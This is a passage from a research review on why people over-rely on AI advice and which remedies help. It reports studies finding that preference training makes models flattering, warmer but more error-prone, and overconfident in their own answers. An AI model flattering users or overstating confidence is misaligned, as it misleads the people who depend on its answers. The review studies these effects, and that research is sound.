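Clearer information did not seem to make people less critical in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. On the law school questions, students rated the AI's written explanations clearer than the other kinds of support, and those who read them corrected the most AI errors. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, the clearest format was a list of the AI's estimated probability for each option. Students who saw it corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read written explanations,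 though the differences between formats could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

### Where do these features come from?

Some of these features probably come from training on people's preferences, as Steyvers and colleagues suggested for confident-sounding explanations. Developers often have people compare answers, then reward the model for the kind those people prefer. An evaluator who can't tell which answer is right may prefer the one that sounds better. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

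The ratings that Naveed and Fain collected suggest how this could encourage flattery. On average, participants rated the standard version higher than the objective version for both satisfaction (4.41 versus 3.76 out of 5) and trust (4.26 versus 3.73). Training a model on such ratings would make it more agreeable, although the objective version was better at keeping to correct answers under pressure. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

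Training a model to sound pleasant can also make its answers less accurate. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. The warm and neutral answers in *The Decision to Verify* contained the same facts, so that experiment doesn't measure any harm from reduced accuracy.

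Training can also make models overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 0.03. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in all, while accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. The paper also cites earlier work by Leng and colleagues (2025), which found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. This trains the model to be overconfident.

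Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the estimate. Three of the four answers tested for each question were wrong, so the models gave this extra confidence mostly to wrong answers. The models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, were far smaller than the leading chatbots, which may behave differently. But when users ask a chatbot whether its last answer was right, the answer appears as the chatbot's own, as it did when these models were most overconfident.

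## Who is misled most, and does experience correct it?

An AI misleads people most easily when they are unsure of their own answer. Experience with the AI helps if they quickly find out whether its answers were right. Otherwise, they seem to learn little from using it. Expertise gives some protection, but experts can also reject more of the AI's good advice.

### Does a bad record put people off?

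Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an adviser is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

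In Experiment 1, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2 they did not. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants were no less likely to follow the adviser after it had given four wrong answers in a row. Even with feedback, 61% switched their answer, well above the 40% or so that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance on a question they were so unsure about.

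The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, so the students may have differed. In Experiment 3, which also compared conversations with one-line hints, they therefore assigned feedback at random. On the fifth question, the adviser now challenged each student's most confident correct answer (95% sure on average). Among the 203 students who had conversations, these shares gave it up:

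| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned which adviser to trust, but this made those with the good adviser more vulnerable to its mistakes. When it gave a wrong answer, two-thirds of them dropped a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned how often the adviser was right, but that did not help them recognize this error.

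Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. People often followed the AI in their first conversation, which supports the claim that trust starts high. The claim that it is only lost from there seems too strong. In Experiment 3, feedback lowered reliance on the bad adviser, but reliance on the good one was 29 points higher with feedback than without it. With about 50 students in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

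Students without feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% of them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had resisted its false answers relied on it just as much later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

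### Who held out?

In the two experiments without feedback, the AI persuaded 89% of students on questions they were unsure about and 44% on questions they were confident about. The comparison is rough because the AI was always wrong on the confident questions but wrong only half the time on the others. People who are unsure of an answer may also change it without advice. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence, which gives about 39% for the unsure students and 3% for the confident ones. Among students who would otherwise have kept their answer, the AI persuaded about 82% of the unsure ones and 42% of the confident ones.

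Confident people were harder to persuade, especially when they were right. Pooling the four experiments, the researchers estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% sure, but 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. Among people who started out wrong, it would persuade 83% of those who were 50% sure and 77% of those who were 90% sure, so most would still accept a correction. But even when people were at least 90% sure of their first answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

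People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, as Shaw and Nave also found. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this trait went with the AI succeeding about 4 percentage points less often. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the AI. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts.

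#### Would a human adviser have done as well?

In Experiment 4, some participants discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant, who had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. People ended with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, counting conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

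The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to follow the advice as the rest of that group. The AI's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When it defended a right answer, it made false statements in 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the humans. The human advisers often knew little about the question, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a knowledgeable friend.

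A good record also increased reliance on the AI more than on human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Can people learn what an AI's "90%" means?

Most people can learn to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence if they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its stated confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

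The AI was right half of the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The table gives its typical confidence, worked out from the study's settings, and how often participants judged it correctly:

| AI's confidence | When right | When wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
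| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. To describe what they had learned, Li and Steyvers used this model:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is right. General trust in the AI is measured by b, and w measures how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. After each answer, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference between v and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong).

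With the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. At first, people treated a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and a stated 90% as about 86%. By the end, they treated a stated 60% as about 32% and a stated 90% as about 99%, so they had learned to distrust the AI's less confident answers rather than all of its answers.

Many people struggled with reversed confidence. Late in the experiment, 44% of that group were still right on no more than 60% of trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Their average w had fallen to about zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

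The conditions for learning were unusually good. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99 under the study's settings. Most of the AUCs that Yona and colleagues reviewed for language models were between 0.70 and 0.85. A user of such a model would see many confident errors and many right answers given with low confidence, and would probably learn more slowly.

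### People who overrate themselves

Some people misjudge their own ability instead of the AI's, and they may rely on the AI too little. A study by He and colleagues compared participants who overrated, underrated or correctly estimated their score on the first six logic questions. The AI was right on four of the six.

| | Underrated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overrated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
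| Correct final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected their own error when the AI was right (RAIR) | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves would have scored 67% by copying every AI answer. They rejected much of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice.

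He and colleagues attribute the low reliance to inflated self-assessment, but the causation could run the other way. Participants counted as overrating themselves if they estimated a score higher than their final one. Rejecting good advice lowered the final score, which made even people with a modest opinion of their own ability more likely to be counted as overrating themselves.

The same problem affects a test of whether feedback helped. Between two sets of questions, some participants did four practice questions and saw explanations of their mistakes. Afterwards, the average score of those who had overrated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, which could be due to chance. The average for those who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the practice made the second group too sure of themselves, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them reluctant to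 use it. But unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to the average on a second test anyway. Across all participants, practice made no clear difference to accuracy on the second set.

### Quiz players deciding when to let an AI answer

Skilled people can learn to use AI better when they see its results quickly, but they often use it at the wrong times. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates for each round. On some questions, any player or AI could interrupt to answer, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Teams could not see an AI's answer before it interrupted, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. Their muting decisions therefore show whether people will delegate to an AI without checking its work.

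Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting the AI than the researchers estimate they would have without muting it. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, and 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. The best moment is a harsh standard, because finding it requires knowing the AI's future answers. Teams usually have to see an AI fail before they have any reason to mute it.

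On other questions, teams gave their own answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one in 27% of cases at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. Some of this improvement may be due to changes in the questions and AI teammates between rounds.

Being good at quizzes did not guarantee that a team used AI well. One strong team rejected too many correct suggestions, and one weak team accepted too many wrong ones, though nine teams are too few to establish a pattern. Agreement from an AI was particularly misleading. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 64.5% of cases. This mistake was understandable, because two matching answers are usually better evidence than one.

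### Does professional expertise protect people?

Professional experience reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
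|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were much harder to mislead, and even they got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so being harder to mislead did not make the very experienced radiologists more likely to reject good suggestions.

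In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among non-experts judging art and by 7 points among dermatology professionals. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to expertise. Non-experts who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them may have been reluctant to take any advice.

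Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar cost among 47 trained tutors. The tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the four versions of the AI's advice, the published figures give:

| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
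| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 82% | 89% |

The tutors followed fewer of the AI's errors than the others did, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Because right answers were four times as common as errors, the tutors ended up slightly less accurate. However, they were no better than the others at the task without AI, so the experiment shows the effect of professional training, and perhaps the confidence that goes with it, without a measurable advantage in skill.

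*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found that experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Perry and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern, since programmers with security experience copied less AI code on some tasks but not on others.

### Why everyday use teaches so little

Even when people learn at once whether an AI was right, they often report no change in their opinion of it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change.

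This isn't necessarily a failure to learn. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The standard rule for updating such a belief is:

New estimate = (10 × 0.80 + right answers) / (10 + right answers + wrong answers)

One right answer raises the estimate to 82%, a change small enough to ignore, while one wrong answer lowers it to 73%. Likewise, people in the experiment were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected, so learning depends heavily on noticing errors.

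Errors are hard to notice in everyday use. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a user learns the truth about one answer in ten, they will discover an average of one error per 200 answers.

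The errors users notice may also be unrepresentative. A programmer soon finds out when AI code crashes, but may never find out that working code is insecure. Someone who sees only the crashes can use an assistant for years, fix every fault they notice, and become more confident in the answers they have never been able to check.

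## Which remedies bring confidence closer to accuracy?

Links to accurate sources have the best evidence of any remedy researchers have tested. But no remedy has reliably lowered people's confidence in wrong answers without changing their confidence in right ones. Many make people less confident in every answer, and some have the opposite effect.

A good remedy should lead people to follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and it should lower their confidence only when the AI is wrong. Anything that puts people off the AI will reduce how often they follow wrong answers, so that measure alone isn't enough. Quick feedback can teach people how reliable an AI is, but everyday users rarely get it, so researchers have mostly tried changing the AI's reply or interrupting the user.

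### Asking again and checking sources

The simplest remedy is to question the chatbot further. Kim and colleagues tried this in their think-aloud sessions. In the first round, participants kept most of ChatGPT's wrong replies. In the second, they repeated the same tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or asking why the answer might be wrong.

Participants submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they corrected a mistake, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. But confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight. Some of the rise was probably justified, since most of the answers were right. But participants also said they became surer when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times, which is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can repeat a mistake. Checking sources helped more, though participants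 still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they did so.

Kim and colleagues then tested the separate effects of sources and explanations with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw one reply from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 7.

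| Theta's reply | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people follow them more when they were right and less when they were wrong, which is what a remedy for overreliance should do.

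Sources made confidence only a slightly better guide to accuracy. Adding links to a bare answer raised average confidence by 0.95 points when Theta was right and by 0.51 points when it was wrong. The difference between the two increases is statistically reliable (p = 0.002). Some of the extra confidence when Theta was wrong may have been justified, because the average includes people who used the links to find the right answer. The published averages don't show whether people who kept Theta's wrong answer became surer of it.

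Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% for those who had none. Opening links may have helped, but people who open them are probably more careful anyway.

All the links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that they found a reply more credible simply because it had links, so broken or irrelevant links could increase overreliance among the many people who never open them.

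Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes about half. People followed 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because only three had self-contradictory replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for the reader. That seems worth trying, because most people followed a wrong answer even when its own explanation disproved it.

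The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. When Theta was right 50% of the time, people got 52.6% of answers right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

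Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways of changing an AI's reply. Their 400 participants answered two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common.

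One group saw ordinary advice. The second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. The third saw the model's uncertain words in pink or red. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what the answer was.

The colours in the third group came from the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. Red marked words below about 37%, and pink marked words between 37% and 61%. These probabilities are an imperfect sign of error, because a word may get a low probability when several others would state the same fact equally well.

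Bo and colleagues analysed only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The table applies the rates from the law school questions to 200 such disagreements. In the first three columns of numbers, the AI is right in 100 cases and wrong in the other 100. The last column shows the total if the AI is right in 180 and wrong in 20.

| Type of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes | Total with the more accurate AI |
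|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56 | 34 | 90 | 72 |
| With disclaimer | 44 | 29 | 73 | 61 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38 | 48 | 86 | 94 |
| Answer not stated | 37 | 42 | 79 | 83 |

Highlighting prevents 18 cases of overreliance but adds 14 cases of underreliance, so the total falls by only four. With the more accurate AI, highlighting increases the total, because users see far more right answers they might reject than wrong answers they might catch. Withholding the answer has a similar effect.

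These counts are only a rough measure of the trade-off. The increases in how often people rejected right advice could be due to chance (p = 0.1 for highlighting and 0.2 for withheld answers), and people might behave differently with a more accurate AI. Bo and colleagues also count following wrong advice as a mistake even when the person's first answer was wrong too. Rejecting the advice then still leaves a wrong answer, which may partly explain why final accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups.

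The jar experiment provides firmer evidence of the trade-off. The researchers withheld the AI's answer by removing the last step of its calculation. People then followed 57% of the bad advice instead of 85%, but also only 67% of the good advice instead of 91%, counting any move towards the AI's estimate as following it. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

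Accepting a wrong answer can matter more than doubting a correct one. A doctor might accept several needless checks to avoid one dangerous error, while someone choosing a restaurant probably wouldn't. A remedy that shifts mistakes from overreliance to underreliance can therefore be worthwhile even if the total number of mistakes doesn't fall.

#### Why would a disclaimer work?

The disclaimer was the only remedy that reduced both kinds of mistake on the law school questions. This is surprising because every reply carried the same disclaimer, so people couldn't use it to tell which replies were wrong. It could only have helped by making them read more carefully.

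The evidence for the disclaimer is also fragile. The improvement in the ratio of good to bad reliance was barely significant (p = 0.04), the researchers tested several remedies, and each person answered only two law school questions. The benefit didn't clearly appear in the jar task. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Regular ChatGPT users have already seen one many times.

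#### What happened to confidence?

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the AI's advice. On the law school questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than when they made the right one (p = 0.02 across all four groups). Only the group that saw highlighted words showed this pattern clearly on its own (p = 0.03).

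The disclaimer again worked best. Among people who switched to the AI's answer, those who saw the disclaimer became more confident even when the answer was wrong, but less so than when it was right (p = 0.04). The researchers found no such difference in the jar task, where only withholding answers improved the link between confidence and good decisions, and apparently not among people who followed the AI.

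People also took longer when the advice had highlighted words or left out the answer, while the disclaimer added hardly any time. In the jar task, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone, people whose advice lacked the final figure spent nearly twice as long as people with ordinary advice. People who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people with ordinary advice did.

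### Does showing the AI's uncertainty help?

A hedge can stop almost everyone from relying on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, and on those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. Small changes in wording also mattered, and the rate was only 52% for answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's".

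In 2024, Kim and another group of colleagues found that the hedge "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the source of this summary, also tested more detailed displays.

With effects this strong, hedges will cause underreliance if they often appear on right answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But even well-calibrated numbers may not improve decisions. In the income-prediction experiment by Ma and colleagues, some participants also saw the AI's confidence. The researchers had chosen cases where predictions with an average confidence of 60% were right 60% of the time, and those with an average of 90% were right 90% of the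 time. People who saw these figures overrelied less but underrelied more, and they were no more accurate than the others.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people which parts of a reply are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, and half of the replies were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each, and a fourth saw every word shaded according to its probability. Participants could open links or search the web before answering, and they rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5.

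| Display | Followed when AI was right | Followed when AI was wrong | Confidence when AI was right | Confidence when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 47% | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| One score | 77% | 56% | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 51% | 4.05 | 3.81 |
| Shaded words | 88% | 58% | 4.36 | 3.98 |

None of the displays made people follow fewer wrong answers. Shaded words made them agree with the AI more overall, while the other two displays made them less confident in their own answers. But this drop was about as large when the AI was right as when it was wrong, so it didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups.

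Participants also rated their confidence in the AI's answer. The group without a display had the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, averaging 4.20 for right answers and 2.80 for wrong ones, a difference of 1.40 points. In the other groups the gap was between 0.57 and 0.96. These differences between groups were not statistically significant, but they give no evidence that the displays improved people's judgement.

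One reason may be that people used the diagram instead of checking. Those who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Another reason is that the scores were often poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select replies with accurate scores, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Their result is therefore better evidence about the uncertainty scores that such models produce than about what an accurate score could do.

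Highlighting words had opposite effects in the two experiments that tried it. People rejected more advice in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, but accepted more in the one by Villavicencio and colleagues. In the first experiment, people had already committed to their own answer, and red words may have given them a reason to keep it. In the second, they had not, and a reply with mostly pale words may have looked reassuring. Neither team tested these explanations.

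#### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A written explanation of uncertainty could direct people to the part of an answer that needs checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people who judged an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Every verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted.

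Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when given either kind of explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its explanations instead of the documents. Explanations seemed most helpful to participants when the AI was right or highly certain, but an effective warning would be most useful when the AI was wrong.

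These participants used evidence much more than Theta's users did, perhaps because opening a document on the same page takes less effort than following a link and searching a website. The task also encouraged them to use it, because their whole job was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

### Making people think before they accept

The other main approach is to interrupt the user. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, such as making people answer before seeing the AI's answer. But Welzel and Vincent note that such measures often reduce usability and satisfaction, which gives companies little reason to adopt them.

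*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested interruptions for AI tools that draw up a plan before they start work. The "Assumptions" version reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, but users thought the "WhatIf" version was more helpful. A developer who chose between them by asking users would probably pick the less effective one.

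Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence before they saw any advice. They reasoned that someone who is wrongly sure of their own answer will reject good advice, and someone who is wrongly unsure will accept bad advice. In an experiment without AI, 241 people did the same kind of income task. Apart from a control group, they used one of three methods:

- *Think the opposite*: before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and gave the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
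- *Betting*: people staked up to ten coins on each prediction, with the coins worth real money.
- *Feedback*: people first made 20 practice predictions, learned after each whether they had been right and whether they were over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

Betting, feedback and thinking of the opposite all improved accuracy. The last two also lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but betting had no clear effect on it. Thinking of the opposite was more demanding than the other methods. People in the control group were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two better-calibrated groups did. People who need such training may therefore be the least likely to ask for it.

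Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. The 57 people who had the feedback session were better calibrated on their first answers than the 60 who didn't, and their final answers were more accurate. They rejected correct advice less often, but they didn't follow wrong advice significantly less often.

When these people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever was more confident. This is sensible if both are well calibrated, and it reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. But it increased errors when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Getting better at judging their own accuracy therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's most confident mistakes, which are the ones this kind of training most needs to prevent.

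It isn't clear that better calibration caused the improvements. The feedback group had also seen the correct answers to 20 practice cases and was right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice. Being better at the task would by itself lower the group's underreliance rate, because that rate counts wrong final answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. The method also trains people to judge their own answers, and someone who goes straight to a chatbot doesn't have one to judge.

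### Clarifying questions can make people check less

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* points out that most research on overreliance concerns choices between right and wrong options. Many people, however, use AI to write drafts and plans. For drafts, PaperTrail lowered trust without increasing editing. For plans, the assistant could first ask the user a few questions, which should improve the plan and might also make the user think about what they need.

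Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect what people do with the plan. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation within a week. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's plan. Each person judged three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. The lock plan, for example, might allow two weeks for delivery. Participants could spot these errors by comparing the plan with the list of requirements beside it.

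| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in a correct plan (0 to 100) | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| Confidence in a faulty plan (0 to 100) | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions increased acceptance of correct and faulty plans by similar amounts. Confidence also rose for both, although the increase for faulty plans could be due to chance (p = 0.12). People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, but their general trust in it did not change, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

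Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the plans made after the questions matched what people had said they wanted, while the other group's plans followed randomly chosen preferences. Good questions may also prevent errors in real use, which this study couldn't show because Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors in both groups. But a plan that breaks a requirement is still wrong, even if it matches a person's preferences better. People overlooked errors more often in the parts of the plan they had just discussed, accepting 60% of plans with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Someone who has said they will install the lock themselves, and sees that the plan follows that preference, may feel that the assistant has dealt with installation.

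After the last task, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty part of the plan 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who reported only suspecting a problem and 92% for those who reported noticing nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, but the results suggest that general warnings so often fail because a vague suspicion hardly changes what people accept. A remedy probably has to help them find the particular error.

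## Do the findings hold in everyday use and with more accurate models?

The overconfidence found in experiments with planted errors probably shrinks or disappears on everyday questions, because current models answer most of those correctly. But people probably still struggle to spot the wrong answers. The evidence from everyday use is indirect, because surveys and usage logs rarely record whether an answer was correct or how sure the user was.

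### Can it be reasonable to follow a wrong answer?

The main objection to the experiments is that their assistants were wrong far more often than real ones. Many were wrong about half the time and some almost always, and participants usually had no way of knowing this. Marcoccia and colleagues, who used almost only wrong AI answers for their film questions, accept that "following AI advice is usually rational". They also point out that when advice is good, researchers can hardly tell a loss of independent judgement from an efficient division of labour.

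Suppose someone working alone gets 60% of yes-no questions right, and an AI gets 97% right. If their mistakes are independent, then in 1,000 questions the AI will be right and the person wrong 388 times (0.97 × 0.40 × 1,000), and the AI will be wrong and the person right 18 times. When they disagree, the AI is right in 388 of 406 cases, or 96%, so the person should switch to its answer every time. The person will then give up a right answer for a wrong one 18 times. Each of these counts as overreliance, but the person could not have done better without some sign of which 18 they were.

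With an AI that is right half the time, the AI would be right in 200 of the disagreements and the person in 300, so the person should keep their own answer. Someone who had got used to switching to the first AI's answers, and did the same with the second, would follow many wrong answers because the habit was out of date, not because they had reasoned badly.

The objection has less force when the user can see that something is wrong. An assistant's good record is a strong reason to accept an answer the user can't assess, but a weaker reason to accept one that contradicts itself. Yet participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly followed self-contradictory answers, and those in Zheng and colleagues' study often accepted plans that broke requirements listed on the same screen. A more accurate assistant would make fewer such errors, but it would not make overlooking the visible ones more sensible.

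### What changes when the model improves?

Take a user who copies every answer and is 90% confident in each one. The table compares 100 answers from a model that is right half the time with 100 from a model that is right 97% of the time:

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers copied | 50 | 3 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +40 points | −7 points |
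| ECE | 0.40 | 0.07 |
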